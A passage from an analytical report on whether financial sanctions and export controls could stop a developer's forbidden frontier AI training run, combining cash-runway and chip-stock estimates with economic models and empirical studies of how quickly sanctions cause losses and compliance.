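A national total also overstates what one developer can use for a single run, because the chips are spread over many companies and sites, and Chinese chips may not perform as well as their specifications suggest. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, with up to 286 MW for AI equipment. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre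 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned size of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000, which is enough for the worked example.

Training seems to take up only a small part of China's stock of AI chips. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all of China's training in a year could be done on about 128,000 H100-equivalents running for four months. The other chips are serving users, waiting to be installed or idle. This estimate rests on several guesses, including that Chinese developers understate their training computation by a third. But even if it is several times too low, the Chinese government could probably take 100,000 good chips from other uses for a run it considered urgent.

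### How many months the money lasts

The time until a sanctioned developer runs out of money is its remaining funds divided by its monthly shortfall. Let *R* be the reserves that sanctions cannot reach, *B* the credit available at home, *S* monthly spending and *V* the monthly revenue that survives the sanctions. The money then lasts

*M* = (*R* + *B*) / (*S* − *V*) months.

If *V* is as large as *S*, the money does not run out. Otherwise, a shortage of cash can stop a run only if *M* is less than *T* − *D*, the time the run still needs when sanctions begin. The formula assumes that suppliers can and will take the developer's money, which is not true for every developer.

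Consider first a developer that owns 100,000 H100s in a state that supports it. It might spend $8 million a month on electricity, $30 million on wages and $22 million on replacement chips, if it can still find sellers. With no revenue and $300 million in domestic banks, it could continue for

300 / 60 = 5 months,

longer than a typical frontier run takes. If its government then lent it $60 million a month, or $720 million a year, it could continue indefinitely. Sanctions would have to work through goods that the state's own currency cannot buy, or by persuading the government to stop.

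A private company that depends on investors and foreign customers has more to lose. OpenAI's finances give an idea of the amounts, though a US-led coalition would be very unlikely to sanction it. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). At the end of March 2026 it held over $73 billion in cash and securities. In the first quarter it had revenue of $5.7 billion and a cash shortfall of $3.7 billion, so it spent roughly $3.1 billion a month and took in $1.9 billion.

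The table shows the formula's results for a non-member company with the same finances and no domestic credit, assuming the company's computing remains available.

| Effect of sanctions | Months of cash |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Company loses all revenue but can use all its reserves | 23 |
| Company loses all revenue and two thirds of its reserves | 8 |
| Company loses all revenue and nine tenths of its reserves | 2 |

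The company's ability to keep training depends more on where it holds its reserves than on whether it keeps its customers. If it lost every customer, its reserves would still last through several four-month training runs. If sanctions also froze 90% of those reserves, the rest would not last through one run unless the company cut its spending or its government stepped in. A company that expected sanctions could guard against this by moving its money home beforehand.

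Higher spending makes a company more vulnerable. OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from a June forecast of $25 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*). At that pace, $73 billion would last about 19 months even without sanctions. Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its October filing for a stock market listing showed $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company like that would start to run down its reserves only after sanctions had cut its revenue.

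Losing customers also frees computing capacity, which the formula leaves out. About half of OpenAI's capacity served its products in 2025. A company that owned its chips and lost its foreign customers could use that half for training instead. The sanctions would then speed up the current run while taking away the money for new chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this on their own, because they rent their computing. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had committed to pay cloud providers about $665 billion for computing up to 2030, and Anthropic's commitments are roughly $800 billion. A sanctioned company with such contracts would lose access to computing long before it ran out of cash.

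The formula is therefore a poor guide for a developer that rents chips abroad. Suppose it has $1 billion in a domestic bank and spends $144 million a month on renting 100,000 H100s and $30 million a month on wages. Its money would last almost six months. But if its cloud provider is in a coalition country, the provider cannot legally take the payment or supply the service, and the training run stops within days. A provider in a neutral country could continue the service unless secondary sanctions deterred it. The developer could also copy its partly trained model home and continue there, if it had enough chips.

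ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more computing power by renting it abroad than from any other single source, and much of it is in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use it for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. One reader objected that rules against sending Chinese user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right to discount the delay, because during a run the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer can give its instructions from anywhere.

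### Why the next run is harder

A developer that cannot buy new chips can repeat a training run of the same size but will struggle to do a much larger one. According to Epoch AI's figures, more and faster chips have together multiplied training computation by about 2.4 each year. With a fixed stock of chips, the developer can increase computation only by training for longer.

A developer that owns 100,000 H100s could train for a year instead of 90 days and perform about four times as many operations, or 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, for about $100 million in electricity. Another fourfold increase in operations would take four years of training in total if every chip kept working, or about five if 9 percent of them failed each year.

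Chips wear out slowly by comparison. At the same failure rate, three quarters of them would still work after three years. In their 2025 accounts, the large cloud companies depreciated their servers over roughly five to six years, a period that reflects how long a server stays profitable as well as how long it works.

Without a halt agreement, a fixed stock of chips soon becomes small compared with everyone else's. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, computing power sold more than two years ago makes up only about 16 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise finds that the last two years' shipments would be most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

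Under a halt agreement, the fixed stock would matter only if the capability the coalition wants to prevent takes more computation than the non-member can manage. Finding better algorithms to lower that requirement also takes chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. A sanctioned developer could move chips from experiments to the main run and finish sooner, but it would learn less about how to improve the next model.

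Making chips at home would solve the problem, but few countries could do so soon. According to the supplement on shutting down AI development, even technologically advanced countries would need over a decade to reproduce the supply chain for advanced chips. China has gone furthest, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei still produces roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

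Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers what would happen if the United States strictly enforced its controls on chips and rented computing. It projects that American computing capacity would grow from 6 times to 12 times what Chinese firms can use in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could reach 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or fall to 5 if it grew quickly. Export controls would account for most of the effect. Financial sanctions could make it harder to pay smugglers and foreign cloud providers, but Chinese developers would still be able to buy Huawei's chips in yuan.

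## Economic theory: how the force of a sanction changes with time

A developer that can afford to finish a training run under sanctions may still stop if it expects the sanctions to cost more than the run is worth. Scholars have disagreed about how time affects that decision. Some have compared sanctions to a slow poison, which weakens the target more the longer it acts. Textbook economics suggests that the target suffers less as time passes, because it finds new suppliers and customers. In *Why do sanctions need time to work?*, van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk (1995) modelled a target that adjusts its economy while it learns how serious the threat is, to explain why some sanctions succeed only after years.

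### Adjustment and learning

In the model, a government profits from something a foreign coalition opposes, and the coalition threatens to cut off the country's trade. This would cause a permanent loss and a temporary one. The permanent loss is the benefit of trade, worth *P* per period, which the country goes without for as long as the sanction lasts. The temporary loss arises because the country's factories and workers are still set up to produce for foreign markets. It starts at *A* and shrinks as they switch to producing what the country needs at home. If a share δ of the temporary loss remains after each period, the temporary loss after *t* periods is δ<sup>*t*</sup>*A*.

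The target does not know whether the coalition will impose the sanction or, later, keep it in place. Such doubts are reasonable, since about a third of the failed sanctions in the data that van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk used ended within a year. The target starts with an estimate of the probability, π<sub>0</sub>, based, for example, on the coalition's record. It then updates the estimate using Bayes' rule, so each period under sanctions makes it more confident that they will continue.

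In every period the target compares defying the coalition for good with complying for good. If *G* is what it gains per period from defiance, it gives way after *t* periods when

π<sub>*t*</sub>(*P* + *q*δ<sup>*t*</sup>*A*) ≥ *G* + (1 − π<sub>*t*</sub>)*q*δ<sup>*t*</sup>*X*.

The left side is the loss the target expects from sanctions. *X* is the extra income from specialising in exports. The target earns it only while no sanction is in force, and it shrinks as the target's economy turns inward. The factor *q* converts a shrinking amount into a constant one with the same present value. It equals (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρδ), where ρ is how much the target values a unit of income next period relative to one now.

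Over time, π<sub>*t*</sub> rises towards 1, which increases the pressure, while δ<sup>*t*</sup> and the temporary loss fall towards zero. A sanction that fails at first can therefore succeed later only if learning outweighs adjustment. In the long run the condition reduces to *P* ≥ *G*, so if the gain from defiance is larger than the permanent loss, the target will give way early or not at all.

In van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's numerical example, both losses are 1.5, *G* and *X* are 1, ρ is 0.9, δ is 0.8, and the target initially puts the probability of sanctions at 50 percent. It complies after five periods, by which time its estimate has risen to 63 percent. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

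| Change to the example | Periods of sanctions before the target complies |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Slower adjustment (δ = 0.95) | 1 |
| Faster adjustment (δ = 0.6) | 7 |
| Gain from defiance of 1.2 | 21 |
| Gain from defiance of 1.4 | 91 |
| Permanent loss of 0.9 | Never complies |
| Starting estimate of 59 percent | 0 (the threat is enough) |

A period can be a week or a year, so these results are not calendar times. But they show that a target holds out about eighteen times as long when it stands to gain 40 percent more. This suggests that sanctions may take a long time to work against a technology that governments value highly.

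A target can learn faster than the one in this example, which revises its estimate as if it had already seen seven such threats carried out and seven dropped, so one more case changes little. By the same formula, a target that had seen only one of each would comply after a single period. No coalition has yet sanctioned a country for a forbidden training run, so the first country to face such sanctions might learn a lot from their first few weeks.

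The model describes an embargo on a whole economy, where losses are heaviest on the first day. For an AI developer, losses may instead start small and grow, because a company with money in domestic banks and spare parts in storage loses little until these run low. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) points out that how much a sanction's early and late effects differ depends on how well the target can reallocate its resources. A developer cannot easily make up for a missing cooling pump by reallocating other resources.

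### What a target does with a warning

A target that sees sanctions coming can build up stocks and reorganise before they start. Preparing reduces its income while trade is still open, so it does not begin as early as possible. In a second example from van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, a target that thinks sanctions are 70 percent likely does best to start preparing two periods ahead. If the temporary loss is three and a half times as large, it starts five periods ahead. A longer warning than that makes no difference.

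Legal procedures often supply the warning. Before the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, it must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its earlier resolutions often hint at that finding, which gives the target a chance to back down without losing face, but also time to prepare. In Europe, too, sanctions have tended to take legal effect well after the decision to impose them. An AI developer could use a few months' notice to bring its reserves home, stock up on spare parts and take delivery of chips it has already ordered.

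Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk conclude that announcing sanctions earlier does not bring compliance sooner. The target adjusts during the notice period, but it learns nothing about the coalition's resolve because no sanctions have been imposed yet. Even a target that has decided to give way will carry on until the sanctions start, since defiance brings no penalty before then. If a training run ends in month nine and sanctions take effect in month ten, such a developer finishes the run and then complies. *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005) describes similar behaviour by George W. Bush's administration, which kept its tariffs on foreign steel until the World Trade Organization authorised the European Union to retaliate. By then the administration had gained the electoral benefit.

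Adjustment also reduces what the target can gain by giving in. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012), in *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, observe that a country which has reorganised its economy to do without trade must reorganise it again to benefit when trade resumes. The offer to lift sanctions is therefore worth most at the beginning, which they use to explain why past successes cluster in the first two years. A developer that had spent a year replacing foreign suppliers and moving its computing to its home country would likewise have less reason to stop training in exchange for relief.

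### A project with an end date

In these models the target can defy the coalition indefinitely, so a sanction that starts late still has time to work. A training run ends, and losses that come afterwards cannot make the developer stop it. Suppose that sanctions cost the target

1 + 4 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>

units in month *t*, counting the first month as *t* = 0. The permanent loss is 1 unit a month. The temporary loss starts at 4 and shrinks by a tenth each month. Over a nine-month project the total is

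9 + 4 × (1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 33.5 units.

If the losses start six months late, only three months of them fall within the project:

3 + 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 13.8 units.

A delay of two thirds of the project thus removes about 59 percent of the losses. This assumes that the target does not use the six months to adjust. If it adjusts as fast as it would have under sanctions, it avoids the period when the temporary loss is largest, and the total loss falls to 8.8 units.

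Delay harms the coalition even more under the slow-poison view. Suppose losses start at 1 unit a month and climb towards 5, following 5 − 4 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>. Over nine months they total 20.5 units, but a six-month delay leaves only three months of losses, which total 4.2 units, about a fifth as much. So the disagreement over whether sanctions have their main effect early or late matters less here than for sanctions without a deadline.

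If the run takes four months and the sanctions begin at the end of month two, the original formula gives a total of only 9.6 units. A three-month wind-down period, as in the Ding case, could reduce that to zero.

### Sanctions that outlast the project

These totals count only the losses before the project ends. If the target expects sanctions to continue afterwards, it also has to weigh the later losses against the value of finishing, and it can do so before it starts. Suppose the sanctions will last until five years after the project began, unless the target stops. With no discounting, the losses total 99.9 units if they begin at once and 93.9 if they begin six months late, so the delay now removes only 6 percent of the total.

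The target may doubt that the coalition will keep the sanctions up for the full five years. The table shows the target's expected losses, depending on how likely it thinks the sanctions are to last that long rather than end with the project.

| Chance that sanctions last five years | Expected losses if they begin at once | Expected losses if they begin six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 33.5 | 13.8 |
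| 10 percent | 40.1 | 21.8 |
| 50 percent | 66.7 | 53.9 |
| 100 percent | 99.9 | 93.9 |

Suppose that finishing the project is worth 60 units to the target. Even slow sanctions then deter the target if they are certain to last, but no sanctions deter it if they will end with the project. When it is uncertain whether sanctions will last, faster sanctions can make up for a lower chance of lasting, and vice versa. Immediate sanctions deter the target if it thinks they are at least 40 percent likely to last, while sanctions that begin six months late deter it only if it thinks they are at least 58 percent likely to last.

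Lasting sanctions also keep up the pressure until the run ends. On the last day of the project, the target in the example can still avoid 66.4 units of later losses by stopping, more than the 60 units it would gain by finishing. The losses it has already suffered don't affect the choice. But this works only if the target believes that stopping will end the sanctions, because otherwise it would do better to finish.

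A study of the war in Ukraine suggests that the prospect of later losses can be a powerful deterrent. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) models two countries that bargain over a dispute, neither of which knows exactly how much the other would lose in a war. The more consumption the two would lose, the more likely they are to settle. Sanctions add to that loss by preventing an attacker from replacing lost trade with trade elsewhere. The paper applies the model to Russia and Ukraine and finds that the sanctions in force in 2024 could have deterred the invasion if they had been credibly announced in 2021 as the response to one.

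This supports the idea of deterrence but reveals little about timing. The model has a single period in which all the losses arrive, so slow sanctions count for as much as fast ones. Mayer and colleagues also assume that peace was certain in 1995 and measure later risks against that year. Above all, they assume that Russia would have believed the threat. Its enemies went as far as they had by 2024 after two years of war, and they probably could not have convinced anyone in 2021 that they would go so far.

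### A target that expects to grow stronger

Deterrence by lasting sanctions may fail if the project changes who holds power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Some writers believe that the first state with sufficiently powerful AI would have this advantage. A government that agreed would expect to be able to end the sanctions, so it would not expect to suffer five years of them. In the example, it might put the chance of lasting sanctions at 10 percent, and its expected losses would then be well below 60 units even if the sanctions began at once.

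It would also value the project at far more than 60 units. MIRI, a non-profit that advocates a halt to advanced AI development, discusses a plan to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that the prospect of world dominance, or the fear that a rival will gain it, may outweigh the threatened damage. The same applies to economic sanctions used for coercion, whereas denial works however much the target values success. MIRI does see some hope in leaders' caution, since a government may avoid a gamble that is good on average if it has a high chance of losing a huge investment.

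The coalition may be unable to carry out its threat. Once the model exists, sanctions can no longer prevent it, but they still reduce the coalition's trade. Some members may also want to buy what the new system produces, or may fear what its owner could do to them. A target that foresees this will discount the threat from the start, even if the coalition means it.

Power shifts make promises unreliable on both sides. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war between states that would both prefer a deal. Nothing would hold the rising state to a promise not to exploit its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight before the shift happens. Powell adds that a state may choose war when deterring an enemy year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Years of sanctions would also be expensive, and a coalition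 that had lost faith in them might turn to force during the training run. A target that feared an attack might stop training or hurry to finish first.

A government that expects later disputes is less willing to comply with sanctions, even without a decisive advantage at stake. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) presents a model in which both sides consider future conflicts as well as the immediate cost of sanctions. A government that expects to clash with the coalition again may fear that giving up its AI project now will weaken it next time.

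The strength of the argument depends on how decisive the advantage would be and on who is training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report several doubts about this advantage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Rivals might protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures or steal the technology, and new inventions would have to be procured and produced before they changed the military balance. A small country that trained a model equal to those the members already had would gain no advantage over them, but it would still have good reason to fear five years without access to foreign banks. The argument is much stronger for a large state close to the frontier, or for any state that expects its next model to improve itself quickly.

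Sanctions might also slow a shift in power without persuading anyone. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) argues that a state can use them to hold back a rival's growing power enough to make a preventive war unnecessary. The sanctions haven't necessarily failed if the rival still grows stronger, since it might have grown stronger faster without them. But according to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the research, weak sanctions leave the balance of power as it was, and very severe ones can push the target to arm quickly or strike first. For an AI project, the equivalent of arming quickly would be to move every available chip to the main training run.

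### Why threats should work sooner than sanctions

A target that would rather stop than suffer sanctions does best to stop before they start. Hovi and colleagues argue that a threat can fail because the target thinks the coalition is bluffing, because it thinks the sanctions will harm it less than giving way would, or because it expects them whatever it does. If the coalition is bluffing, no sanctions follow. If the target is right in either of the other cases, sanctions follow but it has no reason to yield to them. So imposed sanctions can change the target's mind only if it had made a mistake, and only once it learns from events that it was wrong.

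They also calculate how likely sanctions must be for the threat alone to work. In the simplest version of their model, the coalition either imposes sanctions severe enough to make the target yield or does nothing. Let *B* be what the target gains if it gets away with the violation, and *L* the losses it would suffer before yielding. It refrains only if it puts the probability of sanctions above

*B*/(*B* + *L*).

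If *B* is 60 units and *L* is 20, the threat has to be 75 percent credible. If the target could back out after losing only 5 units, the figure rises to 92 percent, because the target would then risk little by testing the coalition's resolve. AI developers also risk little, because one that starts a forbidden run and stops when sanctions arrive still has its chips and a partly trained model. In the formula, it keeps nothing.

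Evidence from less dramatic disputes fits the prediction about threats. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, examined 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. In 69 percent of them, it only threatened sanctions. Targets made significant concessions in 66.7 percent of these threat-only cases and in 41.7 percent of the cases where sanctions were imposed. The difference was largest for labour standards, where imposed sanctions failed all seven times, and smallest for trade, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

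These disputes were about fishing methods and import rules, which a government would give up more readily than a strategic technology. Drezner replies that higher stakes should make both threats and sanctions succeed less often, but should not change which works better. That may be right, but a halt agreement depends on threats succeeding often, and we can't infer from trade disputes that they would. The American procedures were also unusually clear, because laws set out how officials had to make each threat. Threats from a coalition that had to negotiate its response to every case would be harder to believe.

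Sanctions therefore fall mostly on targets that have already heard the threat and decided to bear the consequences. Statistics on imposed sanctions understate what economic pressure can do, since they leave out governments that gave way to the threat alone. These statistics are more relevant to a coalition facing a country that has already begun training. Hovi and colleagues also mention a bias in the other direction. A sensible coalition drops the threat when it sees no chance of success, so the sanctions it does impose should be more likely to work than sanctions would be after the average failed threat.

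How soon imposed sanctions could work depends on which mistake the target made. If it thought the coalition was bluffing, the sanctions correct the error at once. In April 1933 Britain embargoed Soviet goods to free two British citizens jailed in Moscow. Talks began by June and the Soviet government released the prisoners soon afterwards, although Hovi and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove the Soviet government had expected a bluff. Some of the countries in Drezner's environmental cases gave way within days. If the target wrongly expected sanctions to stay whatever it did, a formal promise to lift them in return for compliance can correct that. Libya refused for years to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, partly because it believed the United States would block the lifting of UN sanctions. It handed them over after the Security Council stated that it would suspend the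 sanctions in return.

A target that underestimates the damage from sanctions learns of its mistake only as the damage occurs. Rhodesia's white minority government expected the sanctions of 1965 to fade, but it agreed to a final settlement in December 1979, after years of guerrilla war that the sanctions had made harder to fight. An AI developer that made the same mistake would probably finish its training run before discovering it.

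## Statistical studies: how soon sanctions cause losses and how soon targets give way

Sanctions have usually caused losses much sooner than they have changed policy. In 2022, sanctioned Russian banks lost nearly all their payments in euros within days, while whole economies have typically lost output over a year or two. In the most widely used dataset, 59 percent of successful sanctions took more than a year to succeed.

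### The rouble and Russian banks in 2022

Within four days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar just before the invasion to about 120 by 11 March. At those rates, the price of a $30,000 chip rose from 2.4 million roubles to 3.6 million in just over two weeks.

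The rouble recovered almost as quickly. The central bank doubled its main interest rate to 20 percent, and the government made exporters sell most of their foreign earnings for roubles and limited how much money people could take abroad. Russia was still selling oil and gas at high prices while its imports had collapsed, so it earned far more foreign currency than it could spend. By early April the rouble was back at 80 to the dollar, and by the end of June it was close to 50. At that rate the same chip would have cost about 1.5 million roubles, assuming a seller was willing to supply it.

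After the first few weeks, the exchange rate was a poor measure of the damage. The rouble was strong partly because Russians could buy so little abroad. Output was also slow to show the effect. In spring 2022, many forecasters expected the economy to shrink by about a tenth that year, but it shrank by one or two percent and grew again in 2023, helped by arms production.

Payments to and from individual banks show the effect of the sanctions more directly. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, used daily records from TARGET2, the system through which European banks settled large euro payments. They compared Russian banks under EU sanctions with other Russian banks on the same days to separate the effect of the sanctions from any general decline in business with Russia. The 2022 sanctions reduced payments to and from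 the targeted banks by about 92 percent. Exclusion from SWIFT had the largest effect, reducing payments by 99.9 percent.

Other banks cut payments by about 99 percent in the days between the EU's announcement of the exclusion from SWIFT and the date it took effect. A wind-down period like the one in the Ding case may therefore give a target less time than it appears to, because banks can refuse payments that are still legal.

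Milder sanctions also reduced payments, though by less. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the EU barred some Russian banks from raising money on its capital markets but let them keep making and receiving payments. Payments into those banks' accounts still fell by 59 percent and payments out of them by 50 percent.

These figures probably overstate the loss to the banks' customers. A Russian company could move its business to a bank that the EU had not sanctioned, which would lower payments at the first bank and raise them at the second. An AI developer could do the same, unless the coalition had sanctioned every bank able to serve it. Still, if a developer must pay a foreign supplier every month, sanctions could cause losses within only a few days.

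### Investment and trade in the following months

Investment also responds quickly. Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch (2016), in *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, studied monthly records of investment and lending between Germany and other countries from 2005 to 2014, when Germany imposed financial sanctions on 20 countries. Flows to and from a sanctioned country fell by about half on average. The effect was immediate but seemed to fade after two quarters.

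Flows had already begun to fall in the quarter before the sanctions. To test whether investors were anticipating them, Besedeš and colleagues looked only at the months in which someone could plausibly have expected sanctions. They found little sign of anticipation and attribute the early fall to the crises that led to the sanctions. But *Smart or Smash?*, by the same three economists, reports strong anticipation effects for financial assets. If investors do leave early, a developer that still has to raise money would suffer before the sanctions took effect.

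After a country came under sanctions, German firms that had done business with it increased their flows with other countries by 6 to 12 percent. This increase followed sanctions imposed by the EU alone, but not UN sanctions, which every UN member has to apply. Besedeš and colleagues think firms probably evaded the EU sanctions through third countries. A halt coalition would face the same problem if large financial centres stayed outside it. The German results may not apply to sanctions on a big economy, because Russia was the only target that accounted for more than 0.03 percent of Germany's cross-border flows.

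According to *Smart or Smash?*, Germany's trade in goods with countries under financial sanctions fell about half as much as its financial flows with them, and the entire fall in trade came from cases where export restrictions accompanied the financial sanctions. A developer whose assets the coalition had frozen might therefore still get a foreign cooling pump if the pump was not on the coalition's export control lists.

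Trade often recovers after sanctions interrupt it. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) surveys the research. In one study, sanctioning countries' exports to Iran and Russia fell at first but recovered significantly within two years. In another, Iranian firms redirected two thirds of their non-oil exports to countries that had not joined the sanctions of 2008, and Iran's total exports rose. A third found that the threat of sanctions alone increases trade, because companies stockpile goods.

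### Output over one to ten years

Economists disagree about how much sanctions reduce a country's output and for how long. Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2014), in *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth*, studied 68 countries from 1976 to 2012, controlling for wars, repression and other causes of slow growth. They found that UN sanctions lowered growth in income per head by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points a year on average, and that the effect lasted ten years. Countries spared UN sanctions only by a Security Council veto had no comparable slowdown, which suggests that the sanctions caused it.

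Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2021), in *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions*, found smaller losses. They followed 158 countries from 1960 to 2016 and compared those under sanctions with those that had only been threatened with them. Djankov and Su cite a third study, by Kwon and colleagues, which covers more than a thousand sanctions since 1950 and finds an even smaller effect.

| Study | Loss in the first year | What happened later |
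|---|---|---|
| Neuenkirch and Neumeier, UN sanctions | 4.9 points of growth | Shrank by about 0.3 points a year and lasted 10 years |
| Neuenkirch and Neumeier, US sanctions | 1.9 points of growth | Shrank by about 0.2 points a year and lasted 7 years |
| Gutmann and colleagues, UN, US and EU sanctions | 1.3 points of growth | A further 1.5 points in the second year, with no recovery afterwards |
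| Kwon and colleagues, as Djankov and Su report | 0.4 percent of income per head | No long-run effect |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. UN sanctions bind far more countries than American ones, so they should do more harm. Gutmann and colleagues attribute their smaller estimate partly to their larger share of cases from after the Cold War, when governments increasingly aimed sanctions at particular people and companies. They also find that growth returned to normal after two years but the lost output did not come back, which left the target about 2.8 percent poorer than it would have been. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, find that the loss eventually disappeared.

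All three studies find losses in the first year, but some losses took longer to appear. In the event study by Gutmann and colleagues, foreign direct investment fell by 37 percent in the first year, but total investment and trade did not clearly fall until the second. Financial sanctions seemed to account for most of the damage to growth. That makes them a serious threat to a government that cares about its economy, but most of the harm would come after a training run of three or four months ends.

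A weaker economy would not necessarily mean less money for AI. For a country with an annual output of $1 trillion, a loss of 2.8 percent would cost $28 billion a year. In the earlier example, a government could keep a sanctioned developer running indefinitely by lending it $720 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of this country's output. Governments also seem to protect what they consider vital to security. Gutmann and colleagues found that, under sanctions, the military's share of government spending rose by about two percentage points on average. The rise was clear in democracies from the third year of sanctions, but the evidence for other countries was weak.

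The political effects of sanctions may also fade. Dizaji and van Bergeijk studied Iran, where oil had recently provided 83 percent of exports and about a third of government revenue. Using annual data for 1961 to 2008, they estimated how a fall in oil income would affect imports, public spending, investment and a score for how democratic the political system was. Their method, vector autoregression, estimates how a shock to one variable affects others over the following years. The effects were significant only in the first two to four years. Their 2013 paper, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, adds that the movement towards democracy was significant only in the first two years and reversed after six or seven.

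The data end before the EU's boycott of Iranian oil in 2012, so the model predicts the effect of a boycott from earlier changes in oil income. The results also do not directly show how a boycott would affect Iran's nuclear programme, which a more democratic government might have continued. The Iranian results are best taken as evidence that an economy adjusts within a few years, even when it depends heavily on a single export.

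### How soon governments gave way

Most figures on how long targets take to comply come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a collection of cases that Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott first published in 1985 and later expanded with colleagues. The compilers scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the target changed its policy and how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. About a third of the sanctions succeeded by this measure.

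Dizaji and van Bergeijk used a later edition to work out how long the sanctions imposed after 1945 had lasted:

| Duration | Share of successes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 41 percent | 17 percent |
| 1–2 years | 14 percent | 6 percent |
| 2–3 years | 9 percent | 15 percent |
| Over 4 years | 37 percent | 62 percent |

The table has no row for sanctions that lasted three to four years, but each column adds up to about 100 percent, so the last row probably starts at three years. The 62 percent of failures listed as lasting over four years may therefore include some that lasted between three and four. The failures also include sanctions that were still in force and might have succeeded later.

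In this edition, 55 percent of successes came within two years. But van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, using the 1990 edition, found that more than half of successes took two years or more. The two results are closer than they seem, since about 46 percent of successes in the newer edition came after two years. If durations are in whole years, much of the difference could come from how each study counted a few cases recorded as lasting exactly two years.

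The older edition also includes sanctions from before 1945, such as the League of Nations' measures against Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, which both worked almost at once. Leaving out such quick successes should make sanctions look slower in the newer figures, so it cannot explain why they look faster. New cases and changes in coding are more likely explanations. Van Bergeijk (2019) notes in *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?* that dataset compilers often change their coding when they update, so even similar sets of cases can give different results.

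A more serious problem for short projects is that the compilers rounded some durations up. According to van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, this overstated the length of nearly a tenth of the cases by a factor of four or more, for example by counting a three-month sanction as one year. The figures are therefore too coarse to show how many targets gave way in the first two months and how many in the eleventh, a difference that could decide whether sanctions against a training run worked.

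The largest alternative dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), appears to show much faster results. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) report in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* that 49 percent of TIES cases with a known end date ended within a year and 75 percent within 2.7 years. The average case lasted 2.4 years, compared with 6.4 years in the Hufbauer data.

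These figures don't measure how long targets took to comply, because a case also ends when the coalition drops a threat or lifts its sanctions without getting what it wanted. If nobody mentions a threat again, TIES records the case as ending one year after the last news of it, whatever the target did in the meantime. Almost half the TIES cases are trade disputes, and many involve a threat but no sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues concentrated on prominent conflicts, which are more like a dispute over a forbidden AI project.

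### Success before and after sanctions begin

TIES is more useful for comparing threats with imposed sanctions. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 involved only a threat and 845 led to sanctions. If cases with an unknown outcome count as failures, the target gave way or negotiated a settlement in 262 of the threat-only cases (46 percent) and 314 of the sanctions cases (37 percent).

This comparison makes threats look more effective than they are, because it leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used an earlier version of TIES to analyse 664 threats made between 1971 and 2000, and its figures imply that half of them led to sanctions. If the same was true of the longer period, there were about 1,134 threats in all, of which 262, or 23 percent, succeeded before any sanctions began.

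The same correction shrinks the gap in Drezner's data on trade, labour and environmental disputes. Targets made significant concessions in about 90 of the 135 cases that involved only a threat. If all 60 cases in which sanctions were imposed also began with a threat, then threats alone worked in about 90 of 195 cases, or 46 percent, which is close to the 42 percent success rate of the sanctions that followed.

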